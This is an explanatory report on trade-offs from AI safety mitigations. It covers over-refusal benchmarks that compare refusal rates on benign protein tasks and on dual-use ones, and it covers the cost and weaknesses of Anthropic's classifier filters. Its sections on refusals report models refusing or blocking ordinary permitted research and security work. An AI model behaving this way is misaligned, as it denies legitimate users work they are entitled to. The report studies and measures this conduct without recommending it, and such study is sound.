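Over-refusal tests use harmless requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, the first test made for this purpose, has 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench, which has 80,000, found that across 32 models, safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests.

A high refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the harmful and harmless prompts are otherwise alike. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, therefore wrote 47 sets of three matching protein design tasks. The tasks in each set involve the same kind of work on different proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous microbe, and the dual-use version uses one from the most strictly controlled organisms or toxins. Another 15 prompts are open requests for something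 harmful. The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models in May 2026. The table shows the refusal rates for seven of these models.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
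| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 comes first with 79 points, and Kimi K2.6 gets only 4 because it refuses nearly everything. A weakness of this measure is that the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so answering them isn't necessarily a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets only 13 points, but it scores 92 when the openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones, close to Grok's 97. That comparison is rough because there are only 15 openly harmful prompts.

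A stricter safeguard can make a model refuse more benign prompts without a measurable benefit, as the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 shows. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the 141 prompts, and 21 of these were benign. It could not improve on the dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same stated reason, a safety policy, which suggests that a filter produced many of them. The results therefore describe the service that Anthropic sells, including any filters, and may be weak evidence about the model's weights.

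All the researchers work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their test covers only protein design. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes tests on a wider range of subjects and puts the model's rate of refusing harmless requests among the lowest of any recent model. Both results are plausible, since refusals can be rare overall but frequent in biology. The same unevenness appears in computer security. On test cases for its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

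### Why a good filter blocks mostly harmless requests

Even an accurate filter makes many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the filter stops 95. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 53 for each harmful request it stops. In general, if h is the share of harmful requests, t the share of these that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

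$$\frac{\text{harmless requests blocked}}{\text{harmful requests stopped}} = \frac{f\,(1-h)}{t\,h}$$

Catching every harmful request would reduce the ratio of harmless to harmful requests blocked only from 53 to 50. Lowering the false alarm rate f from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce it to about 5. If only 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, the original filter would block 526 harmless requests for each harmful one. A filter's developer therefore gains most by reducing false alarms, provided the filter still catches enough harmful requests.

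A ratio of 53 may still be acceptable, because a wrongly blocked question can delay a user by a few minutes, while a harmful answer about a weapon could lead to deaths. False alarms also affect some users more than others. If they were random, a person who sent 100 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, a microbiologist may be blocked many times and a cook not at all.

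A system can reduce the burden on users by flagging conversations for later review instead of blocking them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (October 2026) reports that Claude models now assess each conversation after answering. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If that rate refers to harmless conversations, and 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, the system flags about 128 harmless conversations for each harmful one it finds. Users still get their answers, but someone or something has to review the flagged conversations, and Anthropic may keep them for investigation.

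### How Anthropic made its filters cheaper

Anthropic has published the drawbacks of several generations of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first, named after a "constitution", a written set of rules on what is and is not harmful. One classifier read the user's request, and another read the model's answer as it appeared. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

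In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made three changes to the design. They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the request. Some answers look harmless until they are read with the request, so this change made the filter harder to evade. It also increased the computation required by half.

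They then split the work between two classifiers. A small one checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check. It uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. Updated models and more efficient software reduced compute use further.

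The last change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In a trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check. The complete system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, which would have ended in a refusal.

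The table compares the four designs. Computing use is relative to the previous generation's filter, and the last column shows the number of serious weaknesses that hired testers found per million attempts to get past the filter.

| System | Computing cost | Requests refused | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
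| Small and large classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system needs about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the previous generation. If the previous generation still added about 24% to the computing needed, the final system adds less than 1%. It was also the hardest to get past, although the last three figures for weaknesses are based on only two, five and one discoveries.

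Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the apparent improvement can't come from the new design. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, as assumed earlier, a system that refuses 0.05% of requests and catches 95% of the harmful ones blocks about four harmless requests for each harmful one. All these figures come from Anthropic's own researchers.

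Similar designs have since spread to other subjects. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes the same combination of a probe and a classifier in Claude Opus 5's safeguards against cyberattacks.

### Which version did the benchmarks test?

When a safeguard is outside the model, a company can sell the same weights with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, released on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra filters for biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters in these fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

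Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's filters will block some harmless uses. The new model is better at attacking computer systems, so the company chose a wider safety margin while it works on the filters' accuracy. It says the filters cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

Under this arrangement, it matters which version produced a benchmark score, and Anthropic states the version in each section of the card. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all security tests and also produced the leading results in biology and chemistry. Members of the public who use Fable 5.1 may get no answer to some of the same tasks. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but this result doesn't show how often Fable's additional filters block such requests.

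The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that, without safeguards, the model was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's security tests, but that the two performed about equally with safeguards. For public users, the safeguards cancelled this improvement, which was presumably part of their purpose.

### Falling back to another model

A filter can pass a conversation to another model instead of ending it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions a safeguard on the development of advanced language models that passes the conversation to an Opus model. The user still gets an answer, though possibly a weaker one. If, hypothetically, the main model solves 80% of tasks and the substitute 70%, switching in 5% of sessions would lower the average to 79.5%, but a user whose work always triggers the filter would have only 70% of tasks solved.

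There are signs of such uneven effects. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, an article on a little-known site, puts the share of sessions that switch to Opus 4.8 below 5%. It also describes a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling who reported a switch at the start of essentially every session, including one where he had written only "hello!". This is one user's report and may reflect a software fault, but an average below 5% is compatible with some users being switched in nearly every session.

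### What blocked users do next

Filters against computer attacks cannot easily distinguish attackers from defenders, because both look for the same flaws. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up special protection for stored data. A safeguard can therefore delay a legitimate user by days, even if the filter itself takes a fraction of a second.

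IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports similar complaints from people who study the software in their own devices. One user said OpenAI had closed his account after he used its coding tool, Codex, on Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer replied that Codex doesn't prohibit such work, called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem.

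Anthropic has already narrowed one of its restrictions. Opus 5 may search for flaws in source code, which helps programmers repair their own products, but its classifiers still block searches for flaws in finished programs, where attackers look more often. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said the classifiers would trigger 85% less often.

Some users blocked by safeguards turn to models they can run themselves. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, used GLM 5.3, a model with publicly available weights, to find hidden commands in a gas monitor attached to his own propane tank. He said overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models. When a user leaves a filtered service for a model on his own computer, the company's filter no longer applies.

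## How can the trade-off be weighed in a decision?

A team can measure that a mitigation lowers accuracy by seven points, or blocks four harmless requests for every harmful one, but whether to adopt it depends on the values at stake in the particular use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction. The framework calls for organisations to make the choice openly and justify it. A fixed order of steps helps, because the team then has to state what it will accept before it knows which model would pass.

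### The steps in order

Imagine a freight company that wants a classifier to read photographs of parcels and send each parcel to the right handling line. Some senders alter their labels to get lithium batteries, which can catch fire, onto the ordinary line and from there into aircraft. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Name the hazard and the people who bear it. Warehouse staff and aircrews bear the risk of a battery fire, while customers bear the delays when the classifier misroutes ordinary parcels.
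2. Fix the minimum levels, or floors, for accuracy on ordinary and on altered parcels.
3. List the options, including changes outside the model.
4. Measure each option against the baseline model, using the same parcels and the same tricks.
5. Drop every option outside the Pareto set, meaning any that another option matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one.
6. Discard the options that miss a floor and compare the rest.
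7. Test the assumptions by changing the uncertain numbers and checking whether the choice changes.
8. Record who decided, and why.

Identifying who an attack could harm can show that a mitigation is unnecessary. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI in safety systems, recommends analysing possible attackers and victims before choosing a defence. If attackers could harm only themselves, it may be reasonable to leave the defence out. For example, someone who fools an exercise-counting app spoils only their own record, so the developer has little reason to give up accuracy to prevent this.

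The options should include not using AI. NIST's *Manage*, part of a guide to the framework, notes that AI may not be the right solution for a task and describes formally weighing risks against benefits as standard practice.

In its report on attacks against machine learning, NIST (2025) recommends evaluating all the relevant properties together for each new mitigation and plotting the options against the Pareto set. Published results are a poor substitute for this evaluation because papers routinely differ in their assumptions and methods. The plot eliminates bad options but doesn't rank the others. NIST points out that a new method can't simply be called an improvement if it is better on one measure and worse on another.

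### Three models for the parcel line

The company tests three models, whose results are invented for this example. Model A is the baseline. The company trained B and C on parcels with altered labels, and used harder alterations for C.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary parcels | Accuracy on altered parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 20% |
| B | 92% | 40% |
| C | 88.4% | 55% |

C's clean accuracy is 7.6 points below A's, which matches the average loss Bunzel found on CIFAR-10 when comparing robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture. Bunzel likens a two-point loss to an insurance premium and warns that a ten-point loss may make a model unusable. To judge whether a loss is worth accepting, the company has to know how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

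All three models belong to the Pareto set. A fourth model with 91% and 38% accuracy would not, because B is better on both measures.

Let q be the share of parcels with altered labels. Let k be the cost of misrouting one of them, if misrouting an ordinary parcel costs 1. A model with accuracy c on ordinary parcels and d on altered ones then has an expected cost per parcel of

$$(1-q)(1-c) + k\,q\,(1-d)$$

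Replacing A with C adds 7.6 errors per 100 ordinary parcels and removes 35 per 100 altered ones. C is therefore cheaper than A when

$$q > \frac{0.076}{0.076 + 0.35\,k}$$

If the company weighs all errors equally (k = 1), C beats A only when more than 17.8% of parcels have altered labels. If an error on an altered parcel costs ten times as much as one on an unaltered parcel (k = 10), the threshold falls to 2.1%. The table shows the expected costs for k = 10.

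| Share of altered parcels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.120 | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| 3% | 0.279 | 0.258 | 0.248 |

C is the cheapest of the three at a rate of 3% and the most expensive at 1%. A company that has caught a few dozen altered parcels may be unable to tell these rates apart. The cost ratio k matters just as much, because at a rate of 3%, C is the cheapest only if k is above about 7.8.

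The compromise, B, almost never has the lowest expected cost. With k = 10, it does so only when the attack rate is between about 2.0% and 2.3%. If B got 38% of altered parcels right instead of 40%, it would still belong to the Pareto set, but it would not have the lowest expected cost at any attack rate or cost ratio.

### What the floors add

Now suppose the company had set two minimum accuracies in advance. The first is 90% on ordinary parcels, because its staff can re-sort no more than one in ten by hand. The second is 35% on altered parcels, because the spot checks that the classifier would replace catch 35% of them. A falls below the second minimum and C falls below the first, so only B is acceptable, even though C has the lower expected cost at a rate of 3%.

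The two methods disagree because the cost formula lets success on altered parcels make up for any number of errors on ordinary ones. The formula also assigns the same cost to every misrouted parcel, although the damage grows quickly once there are more than staff can handle. A floor represents this limit only crudely. C misses its floor by only 1.6 points, and a model that correctly routed 89.9% of ordinary parcels and 95% of altered ones would also fail.

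At a rate of 3%, keeping the floor means choosing B instead of C, which raises the company's expected cost by 0.010 per parcel. Over a million parcels, that equals the cost of misrouting about 10,000 ordinary ones. If the company could hire enough people to re-sort 12% of ordinary parcels for less than that, it would have a good reason to lower the floor. Lowering it merely because C had the best score would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

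C's advantage also depends on which tricks the test includes. If a new trick reduced C's accuracy on altered parcels from 55% to below 51.6% and left B's unchanged, B would be cheaper than C at a rate of 3%. This worry is realistic, since NIST observes that new defences often appear very powerful but soon fail against unforeseen attacks. It therefore wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

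A team can also build the cost ratio into its test data. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests that rare events with severe consequences should appear in proportion to their risk instead of their probability. If 3% of parcels are altered and k = 10, altered parcels would make up about 24% of the test set. Plain accuracy on that set ranks the three models in the same order as expected cost, but it no longer estimates the accuracy customers will experience.

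### When nobody knows the attack rate

A factory can measure how often dust obscures a camera in one year and expect a similar rate the next. Hostile inputs have no such stable rate, because people decide when to send them. Senders may try altered labels more often once they notice that the labels work, and give up if the labels fail. A rate measured while the company used A may therefore be wrong for C.

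If the company is willing to say only that the rate will be between 0 and 5%, it can compare the models without assigning a probability to each rate. The table again uses k = 10.

| Model | Cost at 0% | Cost at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.040 | 0.438 | 0.103 |
| B | 0.080 | 0.376 | 0.041 |
| C | 0.116 | 0.335 | 0.076 |

A worst-case rule picks the model whose largest possible loss is smallest, which here is C. This choice does not depend on how likely the worst case is, so the company would face C's extra errors every day even if altered labels turned out to be extremely rare.

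A model's regret is its cost minus the lowest cost among the models at the actual rate. At 0%, A has the lowest cost, so C's regret is 0.116 − 0.040 = 0.076. At 5%, C has the lowest cost, and A's regret is 0.103. The minimax-regret rule picks the model with the smallest maximum regret, which is B. This rule suits a company that wants to avoid a large regret whether the actual rate turns out to be low or high.

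However, the rule's choice depends on the assumed range of rates and on which models are compared. If the highest plausible rate were below 3.2%, the rule would pick A, and above 7.3% it would pick C. If the company excludes A for failing the floor for altered parcels, C's largest regret drops to 0.036 while B's stays at 0.041, so the rule picks C instead of B, even though it would not have picked A anyway. The company should therefore decide in advance whether to apply the floors before it calculates regret.

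Neither rule helps much if a sufficiently persistent attacker can defeat every model. NIST cites a result showing that if a language model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. If all three parcel models failed on every altered label, A would be the cheapest at any rate of attack, and choosing B or C would sacrifice accuracy without improving robustness. NIST still considers testing against attacks useful, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack too hard for would-be attackers. A team should therefore state how much effort and skill it expects from an attacker, and measure accuracy against attacks of that level.

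### Three ways to judge acceptability

Weighted scoring multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. The expected-cost formula is a weighted score whose weights come from the attack rate and the cost of an error, but in many scorecards someone has simply chosen the weights. With equal weights, parcel models A, B and C score 58, 66 and 71.7, so C ranks first. With nine tenths of the weight on ordinary parcels, they score 88.4, 86.8 and 85.1, so A ranks first. Whoever sets the weights can therefore pick the model, and the arithmetic makes the choice look more objective than it is. A high score on one measure can also hide a failure on another. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which supports combining any weighted score with floors.

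Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a team has to keep reducing a risk until the burden of the next measure would be too great, which generally means grossly disproportionate to the risk (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*). Some practitioners require a greater disproportion when the risk is greater. Suppose the company treats a burden as grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit. With k = 10, it would have to prefer C to A at any attack rate above 0.7%, compared with 2.1% when burdens and benefits count equally.

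The objection to ALARP is that "grossly" has no fixed value, so two careful teams can reach different answers. The principle is also harder to apply when the burden is itself a danger. Suppose a hospital makes a tumour classifier more robust and its accuracy on clean inputs falls. Missed tumours are then part of the burden, so giving extra weight to safety no longer favours one side.

A stricter rule would ignore cost and reduce every risk as far as possible. European medical-device rules took this approach, and according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the bodies that certify devices reported being unsure how much risk reduction was enough. Some consultants also advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so companies evidently kept weighing costs, but less openly.

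Benefit-risk analysis is a way to judge whether the benefits of the whole system justify the risks that remain. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses an electric current during surgery. Setting its power below the effective level would reduce some risks, but the unit would no longer do its job. Conversely, even if developers have reduced every risk as far as they can, the remaining risks may still outweigh the system's benefits.

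The weakness of benefit-risk analysis is that the people who receive the benefits may not be the ones who bear the risks. The freight company saves money on sorting, while the aircrew bears the risk from the battery on the plane. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that commercial developers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. The two prefer ALARP partly because it resolves doubts in favour of caution. They also want affected people and public regulators to have a say in what counts as acceptable.

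Besides ALARP, the technical report names other principles, including GAMAB (a French acronym), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The 35% floor for altered parcels applies this idea to a single measure. Another principle, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the risk of death from a technology with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

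### What NIST leaves to the organisation

NIST says in its 2025 report that it may not be possible to maximise accuracy, robustness, fairness and other desirable properties at the same time. Vassilev, the report's lead author, called this impossible in a 2025 presentation. The report's "may" fits the evidence better, since training a model against rotated and shifted pictures made it more robust without reducing its accuracy on unaltered ones. NIST also says that in most cases there is no mathematically best trade-off, and organisations have to set priorities according to the system and its use.

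The report's scope deliberately excludes how an organisation should decide once it has the evidence. The older framework, which NIST is now revising, gives a little more direction. Under it, people should choose the measures and thresholds, and give the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death. They should also seek "diverse and multidisciplinary perspectives", potentially from outside the organisation. For the freight company, that could mean asking aircrews what they think of a classifier that misses 60% of altered parcels.

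Neither document supplies numbers, so two companies could follow both and choose different models. The decision therefore has to be recorded in enough detail for someone else to check it. For the parcel line, the record has to include the reasons for the two floors, the assumed range of attack rates, the source of the cost ratio and the rejected options. It should also list what would cause the decision to be reconsidered, such as a new trick or a change in the number of altered labels.

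### Options that leave the model's accuracy alone

B and C both gain robustness but lose clean accuracy. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes a system that can tolerate a failure as preferable to one that relies only on a better model. It also repeats an established order for reducing risk: first a safer design, then guards and protective devices, and last information for users. The company's corresponding options would be to stop accepting batteries from unknown senders, pack doubtful parcels in fire-resistant containers, or warn its staff.

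It could also keep A and add a simple check. In another invented calculation, a scale diverts parcels to an inspector when their weight doesn't fit the declared contents. The scale catches 60% of the altered parcels that A misroutes, but it also needlessly stops 2% of the ordinary parcels that A routes correctly. If each needless stop counts as an error, the combined system handles 94% of ordinary parcels and 68% of altered ones correctly. It meets both floors and beats B and C on both measures. If 3% of parcels are altered, its expected cost is 0.154, compared with 0.248 for C. However, senders who learn about the scale may declare a matching weight. If the scale caught fewer than about 19% of the altered parcels that A misroutes, the system would miss the floor for altered parcels.

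In a machine that moves, the simple component is often a backup controller without AI. A monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs and switches control to the backup when something looks wrong. The backup may be less efficient or may just switch off the power. The monitor can fail because tiny adversarial changes to the input are hard to detect. A model's confidence is also a poor warning sign, since classifiers often give wrong answers confidently. The monitor also has to act early enough for the machine to stop in time.

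A human supervisor is not always a safer backup. The technical report gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice ice on the road, can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

A team can also narrow the conditions in which it uses the model. Suppose registered customers send 80% of the parcels and alter 0.5% of their labels, while other senders alter 13%, so the overall rate is still 3%. If the company uses the classifier only for registered customers, A becomes the cheapest model, at 0.080 per parcel against 0.138 for C. The company then has to sort the other fifth of its parcels by hand and justify a lower floor for registered customers, since A still gets only 20% of altered parcels right.

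For language models, NIST lists similar restrictions, such as limiting the number of requests or the technical settings available to users, and notes that they can interfere with good uses. It also suggests designing the surrounding system on the assumption that a model attackers can reach will produce malicious output. For instance, an assistant that reads emails from strangers might have no permission to send money. This limits the damage from a successful attack without making the model worse at answering questions.

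Limits on a model's outputs, which engineers sometimes call a safety cage, work similarly. An ordinary program calculates a safe range and cuts back any command outside it. The technical report warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which cancels the model's benefit.

For example, an AI controller might adjust a conveyor belt's speed to the flow of parcels, choosing 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 metres a second equally often, for an average of 1.4. A limit of 1.8 lowers the average only to 1.35. With a limit of 0.8, the belt always runs at 0.8, so a single-speed motor would do just as well. If the limit of 0.8 applies only while a light sensor detects someone nearby, which is 10% of the time, the average is about 1.34. Because a loaded belt can't slow down instantly, the sensor has to detect people before they come within reach.

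## Why must every acceptance criterion be rechecked after a mitigation?

Retraining replaces the AI model with a different one, whereas adding a scale beside the parcel line or a speed limit on a conveyor leaves the model unchanged. Test results from before retraining are evidence about the old model. A network uses the same weights for many inputs, so changing them to fix one kind of error can change its answer to any input. The new model may well meet a criterion that the old one met, because the two are usually similar, but the team can't be sure without repeating the measurement.

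The camera at the cutting machine has three acceptance criteria: missed people, needless stops and speed. If the team retrains the classifier to miss fewer people in dust, the dust test shows whether the retraining worked, but not whether the camera still recognises a crouching person or how often it now stops the machine when nobody is there.

### Negative flips

Suppose the camera's old model gets 9,200 of 10,000 test pictures right and the retrained model gets 9,300. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the changed model gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The two accuracies fix only the difference between them:

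$$\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy} = \text{share of positive flips} - \text{share of negative flips}$$

The retrained model's gain of one percentage point may come from correcting 100 errors and making no new ones, or from correcting all 800 old errors and making 700 new ones.

New errors can do more damage than old ones because people adapt to a system's known weaknesses. If the old camera often missed people in grey overalls, the staff may have started wearing orange, but they won't have adapted to a new weakness yet. To find negative flips, a team has to keep the old model's answer to every test case and compare it with the new model's answer.

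### Equal scores, different models

A test set can also fail to distinguish two models that behave differently in use. Researchers call this underspecification. Several models perform equally well on the training and test data, and details of the training determine which one the team gets.

Suppose the camera uses two features, a human outline and a reflective vest, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. It reports a person if the weighted sum exceeds 0.6. Everyone in the training and test pictures wears a vest, so the two features always agree, and any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect results. The original model happens to give the outline a weight of 1 and the vest a weight of 0, so it relies on the outline alone. In a separate test it detects visitors without vests, and the team records a pass.

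The team then retrains with a small L2 penalty. The penalty is lowest when the weight is divided equally, since 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5 while 1² + 0² is 1. The new weights are therefore close to (0.5, 0.5). Every answer on the main test set stays the same, but a visitor without a vest now scores only about 0.5, so the camera misses them.

The tissue-image classifiers that Miller and colleagues compared were equally accurate at the original hospitals, but their accuracy differed widely at a new one. A team that retrains such a classifier and gets the same accuracy as before can't tell from that how well the new model will do at other hospitals.

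### Classes that lose while the average rises

Developers usually choose the strength of regularisation that gives the best average accuracy. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured how this affects individual classes. They trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with random cropping, which shows the network a randomly chosen part of each picture. Cropping is a form of data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training examples. They lowered the smallest permitted crop in steps from 100% of the picture to 8% and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

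Average accuracy rose as the crops got smaller, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. The usual ImageNet test has 50 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, so a 22-point drop in one class means 11 more misclassified pictures. That lowers the average by about 0.02 points, too little for anyone to notice.

Weight decay and dropout also hurt some classes, although neither alters the images. Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a method had improved a given class. At 99% confidence, they rejected it for 2.6% of classes with cropping and 15.3% with weight decay. On another network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the figures were 0% with cropping and 63.9% with weight decay. A team therefore can't assume that a method that harmed no class on one network will harm none on the next.

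The losses can carry over to another task. When the researchers reused the ImageNet networks to identify 10,000 species of animals and plants, training only a final layer, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% as the cropping in the original training got stronger. A team that downloads a trained network may not know which crops its developers used.

Part of the damage on ImageNet came from the labels. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if it shows several objects or fits several classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the cropping experiment and also scored it with corrected labels, which allow more than one right answer. The 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels lost 5 points on average, but only 1 point under the corrected labels. Accuracy on "barn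 spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the corrected labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

Thirty-seven classes still lost more than 4 points, down from 83, and none lost more than 11. These figures may be slightly too high because Kirichenko and colleagues compared each class's best result at any cropping strength with its result at the strongest, so random variation can only add to the apparent loss.

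Kirichenko and colleagues also found a cause of the lower accuracy on some classes. A small crop from a photograph labelled "car" may show only a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to protect the affected classes by not augmenting them, which didn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping for the classes the network was wrongly predicting, such as "car", and raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

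The same thing could happen at the cutting machine. If a crop from a picture labeled "person near" shows only the blade, the camera may learn to stop the machine when it sees the blade with nobody near it. Needless stops would then increase, even if the team had added the crops to miss fewer people.

### Protection that differs between classes

Adversarial training can produce much larger differences. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows the percentage error rates for the two classes with the most errors under ordinary training and the two with the fewest.

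| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

The ordinary network had no robust accuracy on any class, so every class gained some protection. Cats gained the least and lost the most clean accuracy. If the team had required at least 85% clean accuracy on every class, the ordinary network would have passed for cats and the robust one would have failed by 20 points. The test set has 1,000 cats, so the drop in accuracy means at least 235 negative flips, which are images that the ordinary network classified correctly and the robust one got wrong.

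Errors roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the gap could have widened simply because errors rose overall. Xu and colleagues considered this possibility and constructed a task in which adversarial training clearly favours one class. Both classes are equally common and follow bell curves, but one is more spread out and therefore harder to classify.

For a version with specific numbers, let the easy class have its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class its centre at +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the best clean accuracy lies at −0.34. If an attacker can move every input by 1, the boundary with the best robust accuracy lies at 0.24. Moving the boundary there changes the clean accuracies as follows:

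- easy class: from 95.2% to 98.7%
- hard class: from 87.9% to 81.1%
- average: from 91.5% to 89.9%

The average falls by less than two points, but the hard class falls by almost seven and the easy class improves. Dobriban and colleagues found a similar shift against rare classes, though neither class is rare here.

Newer models show the same pattern. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models based on how confidently each predicts the correct class over the others. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of them. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This is partly expected, because multiplying every class's score by the same factor also multiplies the gap.

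Developers can give the weak classes more weight in training, but this mitigation has side effects too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that it lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) lists several later methods with the same aim and adds a penalty based on which classes the model confuses under attack. After using any of these methods, developers have to remeasure both the strong and the weak classes.

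### Weaknesses that move

Protection against one disturbance can increase the damage from another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied networks trained with random noise or adversarial disturbances. Both methods made networks more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and reduced contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.7% to 55.3%.

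Their explanation uses spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Fine speckle has high frequencies because it changes from one pixel to the next. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency because they alter large areas gradually. A network trained with noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog disturbs.

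To test this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total strength and varied its frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the two networks trained for robustness. Those two did far better than the ordinary network when the noise was high-frequency.

If the explanation were complete, training with low-frequency noise would help against fog. The researchers produced random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. In real test fog, this network was less accurate than the ordinary one at every severity, scoring 90.9% against 96.1% in the lightest fog and 46.3% against 74.3% in the heaviest. The researchers had designed the mitigation around the physical properties of fog, and they learned that it made the network worse in fog only by testing it.

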